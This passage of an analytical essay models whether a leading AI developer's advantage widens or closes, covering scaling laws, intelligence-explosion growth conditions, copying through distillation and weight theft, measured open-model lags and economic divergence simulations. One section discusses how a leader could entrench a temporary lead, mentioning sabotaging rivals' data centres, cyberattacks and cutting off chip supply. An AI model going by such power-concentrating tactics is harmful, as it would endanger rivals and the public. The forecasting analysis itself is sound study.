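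Even a permanent lead in compute might not produce a permanent lead in what AI systems can do. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the larger developer's grows 14-fold.

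Gundlach and colleagues measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In their model, loss depends on effective compute C as

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute reduces the loss below 1.7, and halving the part above 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much compute. The large developer gets close to 1.7 first and then has little left to gain, while the small one keeps improving. Under this formula, the gap in loss between them peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks. Under an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057, it peaks after nine to ten years.

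| Years from equal start | Gap in loss | Ratio of effective compute | Years until the small developer reaches the large one's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 46 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 340,000 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 110 billion | 19 |

Only the gap in loss narrows, while the ratio of effective compute grows very quickly and the time lag grows by more than eleven months every year. Whether the small developer is catching up therefore depends on whether the last hundredth of a point in loss matters.

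A year later, three members of the original team and two colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap always closes on any measure with an upper bound, as long as more compute never lowers performance. On an unbounded measure that behaves regularly, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. If two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the logarithms of their compute grow linearly, and the ratio of those logarithms approaches a constant. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference, so performance that rises exactly as log(log C) leaves a permanent gap.

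A lead in the same skill can look small on a bounded measure and large on an unbounded one. Suppose a follower makes an error once in every 1,000 steps of a task and the leader once in every 10,000. Their accuracy per step differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if one error ruins the whole task, the follower has an even chance of completing about 690 steps and the leader about 6,900. When Fogelson and colleagues extrapolated METR's data, the gap in time horizon kept growing, while the gap in success rates on tasks of fixed length rose and then fell. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power doesn't help against people, but it still helps against another chess program.

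In a contest between rivals, unbounded measures often seem more relevant, because an AI developer is competing against another developer, not a fixed exam. Gundlach and colleagues make an exception for adversarial settings for this reason. Their evidence of convergence is also limited. On one knowledge test, the gap between the best models overall and the best that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) narrowed, but a bounded test would eventually show such narrowing anyway. When they compared models by size, the gap was constant or widening, and they called the data inconclusive.

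The more serious limitation for self-improving AI is that both developers in the model have the same algorithms, so the leader cannot use its better AI to speed up its own research and keep the results secret. Fogelson and colleagues point out that even a slow rate of shared progress eventually closes a bounded gap, but that could happen long after the leader has done whatever it wanted to do. The argument shows that buying more compute has diminishing returns on some measures, but not that a feedback loop in research would have them too.

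### Superexponential growth without a blow-up date

With enough compute, acceleration could still run into a limit on speed. The power law with positive ε has a blow-up date, but Ord shows that acceleration does not require one. Take any growth law of the form dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes dA/f(A) units of time, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

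t = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A blow-up date exists only if this total is finite. The total is finite for f(A) = A^(1+ε) with any positive ε, but infinite for f(A) = A × ln A, although growth in that case is still superexponential because ln A grows exponentially.

A lead still widens without limit under this second law. The logarithms of both actors' levels grow at the same proportional rate, so the ratio between the logarithms stays constant. If the leader starts at 200 and the follower at 100, the leader will be at 40,000 when the follower reaches 10,000, and at 8 million when the follower reaches 1 million, so the ratio between their levels goes from 2 to 4 to 8.

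Ord thinks growth without a blow-up date is more likely, because AI improves in rounds. A person or an AI system has to design a successor, train it and put it to work before the next round can begin. The length of a round, called the generation time, could be seconds for improving the software tools around a model, months for a better training process, or decades for a new way of printing chips.

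If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level is finite at every date, however large the gains become. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after 15 months, about 3.3 million. A continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after three months.

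Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact requirements. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. A blow-up date exists if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The improvements ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have no finite sum, so the level eventually passes every bound. This is the boundlessness condition.

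Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. If rounds take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding the same small amount each time is enough for a blow-up. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and no amount of improvement per round produces a blow-up. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model met both conditions by assuming that AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chip factories and training runs cannot speed up indefinitely, so the Zeno condition almost certainly fails in practice.

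### Leads measured in rounds

Shortening the generation time T also widens a lead directly, even if each round achieves no more than before. If each round multiplies the level by m, and a follower retraces the leader's path after a lag τ, the leader is τ/T rounds ahead and the lead ratio is m^(τ/T). If each round improves the technology by 50%, a three-month lag gives a ratio of 1.5 when rounds take three months, 3.4 when they take one month and about 195 when they take a week. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, the ratio stops rising.

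It can keep rising if the gain per round also grows. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, which correspond roughly to

A = e^(0.05t²)

with t in months. This path never blows up. If a follower is three months behind on it, the lead ratio is

e^(0.05t²) / e^(0.05(t−3)²) = e^(0.3t − 0.45)

The ratio rises by 35% every month, from about 23 at month 12 to about 850 at month 24, so a follower falls far behind even without a blow-up date. But the technology must have a lot of room to improve, because the leader's level rises about 1,300-fold by month 12 and about 3 trillion-fold by month 24.

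Growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30% could be the beginning of hyperbolic growth or of a short burst. Measurements over a limited period cannot show which, because the blow-up condition depends on the whole path, including levels that nobody has reached. Ord regards a measured ε above zero as some evidence for an explosion and one below zero as some evidence against, but neither as decisive, because a system can slow down and later speed up, or the reverse. He suggests that companies report their generation times, which would at least show how much further the rounds could shorten. For a follower, it is more useful to ask how long growth rates will keep rising, because the ratio between the leader and the follower grows for as long as they do.

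### How far software could improve

The technology itself may also reach a ceiling. Ord lists many possible ceilings, from the limits of what any mind could work out to the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. An intelligence explosion might stop at one of the lower ceilings, far below perfect intelligence.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how far AI software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement will remain when AI can fully automate AI research. For the part beyond the efficiency of the human brain, they asked people to name possible improvements and guess the size of each. Davidson called the estimates especially speculative and later agreed that the true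 uncertainty is far wider than the range in their model.

Though rough, this range helps show whether a small lead could become a large one before the leader reaches the ceiling. By the earlier calculation, turning a 10% lead into a tenfold one takes the leader about 2 orders of magnitude of improvement if ε is 1, but 7.4 if ε is 0.2 and 14 if ε is 0.1. A ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away would therefore leave plenty of room if ε is 1, but too little if ε is 0.2. If ε is 0.1, even the top of the range would barely be enough. Acceleration could also end before the ceiling, since r could fall below 1 as the easier improvements run out.

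Better chips and more chip factories would add much more room for growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that effective compute could rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, though acceleration through hardware would start more gradually than acceleration through software. A lead that stopped growing at the software ceiling could start growing again as hardware improved.

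Some measures of AI have no ceiling even when the underlying skill does. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes. On this measure, a leader that never fails would have an infinite lead over a follower that fails once in a million tasks, though hardly anyone would notice the difference.

### The path of a lead from start to ceiling

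Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Growth is exponential while people do the research, then becomes superexponential as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, provided that each generation brings the same proportional gain. Finally, progress slows as the technology approaches its ceiling.

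Suppose the leader's technology initially doubles once a year. Its growth rate rises steadily over 12 months until the technology is doubling once a month, and growth stops at a ceiling about a billion times the starting level. The follower takes the same path three months later.

| Months since the leader began to accelerate | What is happening | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both still double once a year | 1.2 |
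| 6 | Both are accelerating | 2.4 |
| 12 | The leader reaches full speed | 6.3 |
| 15 | The follower reaches full speed | 8 |
| 35.5 | The leader reaches the ceiling | 8 |
| 36.5 | The follower is still improving | 4 |
| 38.5 | The follower reaches the ceiling | 1 |

In this example, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's rises during the superexponential phase, stays at 8 for about 20 months, then falls to 1 in three months. The follower remains three months behind until the leader reaches the ceiling. A more realistic, gradual ceiling would make the ratio start falling earlier and fall more slowly. If the ceiling were only 90 times the starting level, the leader would hit it at month 12, just as it reached full speed, and the ratio would never exceed 6.3.

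The ratio returns to 1 only if both actors face the same ceiling. A leader with a better design or exclusive training data might have a higher ceiling and stay ahead until the follower found an equivalent. Even at the same software ceiling, an actor with twice the compute would be more powerful because it could run twice as many AI workers.

### Making a temporary lead permanent

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it while it lasts. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close but warn that small groups could accumulate power before it does.

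To turn a temporary lead into a permanent advantage, the leader has to make a change that lasts after the follower's technology catches up. Compute is the clearest example. A leader that acquired twice its rival's hardware while its lead was largest would still have a twofold advantage when both reached the software ceiling, and a larger one if experiments had become the bottleneck before either got there. The leader could also take control of resources that nobody yet owned, or keep the follower from ever reaching the ceiling, for example by sabotaging its data centres or cutting off its chip supply.

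The peak must also last long enough for the plan to succeed. If the leader has N doublings left when it reaches full speed, and each takes time T, the ratio stays at its maximum for N × T minus the lag. In the example above, N is 23.5 and T is one month. With the same number of doublings left, faster growth makes the peak higher but shorter. If the technology doubled every week instead, a three-month lag would give a ratio of about 8,000, but the peak would last only about ten weeks. That might be enough time for a cyberattack or for buying up existing hardware, but a new chip factory takes years to build. A leader with such a brief peak would therefore depend on plans that need little construction, unless its AI could also speed up the construction.

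## When copying and leaks let a follower catch up

Most of the results so far assume that rivals learn nothing from each other. In practice, followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers and sometimes steal its secrets. All of this helps them catch up, so superexponential growth widens a lead only if it outpaces copying.

### How fast growth must be to outpace copying

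Take a leader at level L and an equally productive follower at level F, whose own research follows the power law with acceleration exponent ε. Let x = ln(L/F) be the gap in logarithms, which is 0 when the two are level and 0.69 when the leader is at twice the follower's level. Suppose that copying closes a share s of this gap per year. When the leader grows at rate g, the follower's own research makes it grow at g × e^(−εx), so the gap changes at

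dx/dt = g(1 − e^(−εx)) − sx

For a small gap, 1 − e^(−εx) is almost equal to εx, which gives

dx/dt ≈ (εg − s)x

A small gap therefore grows at rate εg − s and widens only if g exceeds s/ε. If ε is zero or negative, any steady copying eventually closes the gap.

Doubling times make the condition easier to apply. The leader's technology doubles every ln 2 / g years. Copying alone would halve the gap every ln 2 / s years, its half-life. The gap widens only if the doubling time is shorter than ε times the half-life. The table gives the longest doubling time, in months, at which a small lead can hold steady.

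| ε | Half-life of 6 months | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

In Chan and colleagues' illustration of automated research, ε is 0.39 and efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. With a one-year half-life, the doubling time must be below 4.7 months for a lead to widen, so the lead would only just start to widen. In Eth and Davidson's example, efficiency doubles in three days, but a lead would not widen at any half-life because r is 0.9, which makes ε negative.

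Since growth speeds up when ε is positive, a lead can shrink first and widen later. Suppose ε is 0.5, the half-life is one year, and a leader with a 10% lead is initially doubling its technology level once a year. The lead shrinks to about 7% over the first 17 months. By then the leader has quadrupled its technology level and is doubling it every six months, so the lead starts to widen. It returns to 10% about 28 months after the start. Without copying, it would have reached 54% by then.

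When the gap x is small, the time lag is x/g, and it shrinks at rate s however fast the technology grows. Acceleration widens x at rate εg, but it also raises g at rate εg, so the two effects cancel. In the example, the follower starts 50 days behind and is 10 days behind after 28 months, although the leader is 10% ahead on both dates.

Copying also limits a lead that comes from a lasting difference in growth rates. In an earlier example, the leader grew exponentially at 50% a year and the follower at 40%, so the ratio between them doubled every ten years without limit. If copying has a half-life of one year, the lead settles at about 10%.

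### Two economic models of catching up

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly to explain differences between countries. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps argued that education matters because educated people adopt new methods sooner. In the simpler of their two models, the technology in use lags the best available technology by a fixed time, so a follower retraces the leader's path after that delay. The delay is shorter when people are more educated.

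In their second model, a follower at level A improves in proportion to its distance from the best technology, T:

growth rate of A = Φ(T/A − 1)

Φ is the speed of adoption. If the frontier's technology level T grows at a constant rate g, its ratio to the follower's level A settles at 1 + g/Φ, so every follower ends up a constant relative distance behind. With g at 2% a year and Φ at 4%, the ratio is 1.5 and the follower is about 20 years behind. If frontier growth rises to 20% and Φ stays the same, the ratio rises to 6 but the lag falls to nine years.

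Jess Benhabib and Mark Spiegel changed one feature of this model in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2005). They let copying contribute

c(1 − A/T)

to the follower's growth, where c is again a speed of adoption. In Nelson and Phelps's formula, a follower that is extremely far behind copies extremely fast. In Benhabib and Spiegel's, copying never adds more than c, however much there is to copy. A follower whose own growth plus c is less than the leader's growth drops further behind forever.

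Suppose the follower's own research gives it growth of 30% a year and its speed of adoption is 40%. If the leader grows at 50%, the lead ratio settles at 1.5 in Nelson and Phelps's model and at 2 in Benhabib and Spiegel's. If the leader speeds up to 80%, the ratio rises to 2.25 in Nelson and Phelps's model but grows without limit in Benhabib and Spiegel's.

Data on national productivity from 1960 to 1995 fitted Benhabib and Spiegel's version better. They identified 27 countries with too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the leader, and 22 of them grew more slowly than the leader over the next 35 years. Their version also seems to better describe AI developers that are far behind, because these developers can do little with a copied method if they lack the chips and engineers to apply it. The models differ much less for close rivals.

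In both models, how quickly the follower adopts technology depends on its people and does not change when the frontier advances faster. Researchers disagree about whether that would hold for AI.

### Would AI speed up copying as well?

Kokotajlo based much of his 2019 argument on the expectation that leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common as research sped up, because both would still depend on human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. England tried and failed to keep early industrial technology within its borders, but Kokotajlo thought that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

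He also described a simple model in which every project chooses whether to publish each discovery or hoard it. All projects can use the public discoveries, so the project with the largest private hoard is ahead, even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead. He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a highway, which stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows. If 90% of the progress comes from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in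 seconds shrinks dramatically.

The correction matters because Kokotajlo originally claimed that the same time lag gives the leader a bigger advantage as progress speeds up. When most progress is public, the lag shrinks as the pace rises, so the ratio between leader and follower hardly changes. Kokotajlo concluded that widely shared progress makes a decisive strategic advantage unlikely. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage.

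In a later exchange with Tom Davidson of Forethought, Kokotajlo argued that if one country's progress became 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need roughly as long as before to take apart its products and work out how to make them. He added that spying would get harder, because AI systems would hold the secrets that human employees hold today.

Davidson replied that copying should speed up at least as much as invention, because a copier with capable AI starts with clues, such as a finished product or a public demonstration. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers with equally good AI, but not for those well behind. He estimated that at the fastest stage of *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, AI speeds up research about 100 times as much as AI from six months earlier. Davidson agreed that reverse engineering could be too slow in that case, at least until software progress levelled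 off.

The disagreement is about how s changes when g rises. Suppose the doubling time and the half-life are both one year today and ε is 0.2. If s stays constant, the gap starts to widen once growth is five times as fast. If s rises with the square root of g, growth has to be 25 times as fast. If s rises in proportion to g, the gap never widens, because speed affects both sides of the condition equally. A follower copies with its own AI, so s probably keeps up with g when the lag is short and falls behind when it is long. Copying would then tend to eliminate small leads but not large ones.

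Davidson also argued that the leader's sales would spread its technology. AI companies could earn far more by serving customers abroad than by refusing them. A German manufacturer could rent American AI, rather than rely on second-rate AI, and use it to copy the products of other American firms. Competition between AI sellers would make such copying hard to prevent, although a single company that both sold the AI and invented the products would have good reason to forbid it. Kokotajlo expected such a company to keep its best system for itself and sell the second best.

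Paul Christiano objected to the 2019 argument, saying that a project that refuses to sell its technology has less money for research than rivals that sell theirs. But a company can sell access to its system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and this limits copying much more than it limits income.

### How AI technology spreads

The channels differ in what they pass on. Papers and former employees pass on methods, which the follower still has to put into practice. Distillation, which here means training a model on another model's answers, passes on abilities without the methods that produced them. Stolen or published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, give the follower the complete model.

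Methods can spread within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the gap between open and closed models as moving in cycles, in which one developer jumps ahead with an advance, then others identify what it did and catch up.

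Even a follower who learned every secret on release day would need time to train a new model. If training takes three months, the lead ratio cannot fall below 1.19 when the technology doubles yearly, or below 8 when it doubles monthly. The formula with a constant s leaves out this delay, so it understates the lead when growth is very fast.

Publications and staff moves help leaders as well as followers. Epoch AI notes that large companies read the academic literature and can study open models, and that researchers move in both directions. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

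*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and every developer can build a better model with the compute it already has (the performance effect). Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread. If a leader has 100 times a follower's compute and both become ten times as efficient, the follower can do things it previously lacked the compute for, but the leader's effective compute is still 100 times as large. The ratio shrinks only when the follower gains something the leader already had. It can grow if the new methods work best at large scale, as the transformer does.

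Distillation mainly helps followers, since leaders have no stronger public model to learn from. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of training on millions of exchanges with American models. Epoch AI's essay mentions an estimate that another Chinese company, MiniMax, may have gathered 100 billion tokens from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. By comparison, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones.

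How well distillation works depends on the size of the model that learns. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and solved 79.8% of problems from a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind, and strong reasoning generally requires a model to learn from its own trial and error.

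Stealing the leader's weights closes much of the gap at once, but the gap reopens as the leader trains a successor, unless the thief can also match the leader's methods and hardware. One theft every two years that removes three quarters of the logarithmic gap has the same average effect as steady copying that halves it every year. Theft may help less when progress is fast, because the stolen model is soon out of date and the thief needs time to learn how to build on it.

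Open-weight releases legally give everyone a complete model, but they depend on companies choosing to make them. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but by 2026 the company was moving away from them. The Chinese company Baidu moved toward open models after DeepSeek released R1.

Together, these channels seem to make up for a large part of some followers' disadvantage in compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, scored almost as high with about one eleventh of the training compute. Allowing for the small difference in scores, Kimi K2.5 used training compute about nine times as efficiently. Software progress of three- to tenfold a year would account for a factor of about 1.7 to 3 over that time, leaving a factor of three to five. This remainder could come from copying, Moonshot's own discoveries or training aimed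 at benchmarks. Epoch AI also labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

### How far behind followers are

A published lag is usually the time between a follower's model and the first leading model that was about as good. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's present level.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's capabilities index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Each point on the index represents about 15% more effective compute, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into a ratio of effective compute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, runs its own benchmarks, most recently for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI)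 tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer comparison of the same kind.

| Follower | Date | Time lag | Ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic, behind OpenAI (Epoch AI) | April 2026 | About 7 weeks | About 1.5 in effective compute | The leader changes often |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months | About 2.7 (7 points) | – |
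| Open-weight models (Edwards and Emberson) | January–May 2026 | 4 months | About 3.1 (8 points) | Slightly wider |
| Chinese models (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | – | No clear trend |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months | – | – |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months | 5.6 in odds on one coding test | Narrower than for DeepSeek |
| Open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | – | Narrower than 6–10 months in 2025 |
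| Open-weight models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months | – | – |

The figures in the top row come from comparing individual models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April, against 156.6 for Google's best model and 156.2 for Anthropic's. OpenAI had passed both rivals' scores seven weeks earlier, but Google had been ahead of OpenAI for two weeks before that. The margins of error overlap, so even the order is uncertain.

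Followers appear closest on public tests. GLM-5.2 came within 1.6% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models translate software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. The 5.6-fold difference in odds comes from these scores. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Developers can train for public tests, so the longer lags are probably more accurate.

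Headline percentages are even less informative. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Both figures are differences in scores, which can be small even when the follower is six months or more behind.

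Two assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, differ widely. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Hacking may be an unusually weak area for Kimi K3, but these results don't support the view that it erased the American lead.

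It is unclear whether the gap is widening. Edwards and Emberson found that it had grown slightly, while AISI found that it had narrowed. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a different index and found that the lag of open models fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2. Yet *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025, a month after the largest gap in yaroslavvb's data. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so a single release can change the apparent trend. In November 2026, Ahmed reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

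These series also give a very rough estimate of the half-life. The fall yaroslavvb measured implies that the lag halves about once a year. AISI's figures suggest nearly two years, and Edwards and Emberson's suggest no net catching up. Copying is probably faster than these net figures imply, since leaders usually have more compute. If the half-life is one year and ε is 0.2, a small lead widens only when the technology doubles in less than 2.4 months. Estimates of three- to tenfold progress a year mean that AI software now doubles in efficiency every 3.6 to 7.6 months, so automated research would have to be considerably faster than today's for a small lead to widen. If ε is 0.5, the faster estimates of today's pace would be enough, provided that AI did all the research.

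The ratio of effective compute between frontier and open models could grow even if the time lag stayed the same. If open models stayed four months behind while the whole frontier sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic, the gap would widen from 8 points to about 15, or from about threefold to about eightfold in effective compute.

Outsiders also can't see the whole gap, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch AI warns that the true gap is therefore probably larger than the measured one. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, without a score. If the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and followers release theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months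 is really seven, and a measured threefold ratio is really about sevenfold. Outsiders also cannot distil a model they have no access to. For self-improving AI, the internal gap matters more than the public one, because a company can use its best model for research without selling it.

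## Leads that grow through deployment, income and hardware

Copying shrinks technological leads, but a leader may also have more customers, income and hardware than its followers. If income from AI pays for more chips, and more chips lead to better AI, a lead could compound even if AI never speeds up AI research. Sytsma tested this idea with a model of two economic blocs. He calls the outcome a decisive economic advantage, a gap that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance without a large outside shock.

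### The four gaps

Each gap in the model is a gap in logarithms, as in the previous section, so a hundredfold lead is a gap of 4.6. The gaps are:

- x, technology: how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI system does the work.
- z, deployment: how much labour AI adds to the human workforce.
- h, hardware: how much capacity there is to run AI.
- κ, capital: the factories, buildings and other equipment per person.

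Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can. If one AI worker does as much as one person, a bloc with three AI workers per person has four units of labour per person. A bloc with one AI worker per person has two, so z between them is ln 2, or 0.69.

The gap in income per person is

y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z)

If capital adjusts quickly, investment flows to the more productive bloc until κ equals x + z, and then y also equals x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, 70% of the productivity gap appears in income immediately and the rest follows gradually. At Sytsma's depreciation rates, half of that remainder takes 8 to 14 years to appear.

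Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change as follows. (The letters differ from Sytsma's, whose β and λ would clash with those in Jones's equation.)

dx/dt = ax + p × min(z, h)

dz/dt = bz + qx − w × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ch + vy

The coefficients a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own. If a coefficient is negative, its gap shrinks as the follower copies, adopts or builds. If a is positive, the technology gap widens on its own, as it might with self-improving AI. For small gaps, a corresponds to εg − s in the previous section, the effect of acceleration minus that of copying.

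The other coefficients link the gaps to each other. Developers learn from AI that people use at scale (p), better AI gets more use (q), and higher income buys more hardware (v). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the hardware shortage limits deployment (w), and developers learn only from the AI that the hardware can run.

### When a loop overcomes catch-up

As long as hardware is plentiful, technology and deployment form a loop of their own. If a and b are both negative, the lead still grows when

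pq > ab

The left side is the strength of the loop and the right side is the strength of catch-up. If each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, ab is 0.04, so the gaps grow if p and q are both above 0.2. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, p and q are both 0.9. The logarithmic gap then doubles in about a year. Each doubling squares the ratio, so a lead of 1.5 becomes 2.3 after one doubling and 5.1 after two.

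Such rapid deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware. From then on deployment can only grow as fast as hardware does, and the loop runs from income to hardware, from hardware to deployment, and through learning back to technology and income. With a and c + v both negative, and capital adjusting quickly, the lead grows when

pv > a(c + v)

In the same illustration, v is 0.1 and c is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the logarithmic gap now takes 4.5 years to double. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it also protects the lead, because the follower has less income to buy hardware with. If the leader earns a hundred times as much as the follower and spends 10% of its income on hardware, it spends ten times the follower's entire income.

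If a is positive, the lead grows for all values of the other coefficients in the ranges Sytsma considers. Slow capital delays the effect on income but does not prevent it.

### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the true coefficients, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges: a from −0.30 to 0.50, p and q from 0 to 1, and v from 0.003 to 0.1. In each run the leader had an outside advantage in technology, deployment and hardware for 3 to 24 months, and the contest then continued until year 20. Sytsma did 500 runs for each combination of head start and capital speed.

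| Head start | Lead dies out (fast / slow capital) | Income gap reaches 100-fold, fast capital | Income gap reaches 100-fold, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

Overall, the lead would eventually die out in about 21% of runs and reached a hundredfold income gap in 51%. In the remaining runs, the coefficients implied a growing lead, but the gap stayed below a hundredfold. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how many leads died out, because that depends on the coefficients, not the starting point.

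If two economies started level, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive *a*, 80 reached it through hardware and reinvestment, and two through deployment alone. In his shorter essay, Sytsma gives median times of about 10 years for the runs with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years for the others.

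So a lead can compound without self-improving AI in this model, but it seldom becomes extreme within 20 years.

### How much the ranges decide

The range for a makes it positive in 62.5% of draws. No lead can die out when a is positive, so the share of leads that die out could not have been much above 37.5%, whatever else went into the simulation. Sytsma's finding that most contests diverge therefore follows largely from the range assumed for a.

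The outcome depended strongly on the sign of *a*. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative *a*. The lead died out in some 840 of them (56%) and reached a hundredfold gap in 82 (about 5%). Among the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *a*, 78% reached a hundredfold gap. If *a* had been positive in only a quarter of draws, with the same rates in each group, about 24% of all runs would have reached that gap instead of 51%.

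Both ends of the range for a are questionable. The lower end, −0.30, means that a technology gap takes at least 2.3 years to halve. Some published series on open AI models suggest halving in one to two years, although others show no catching up.

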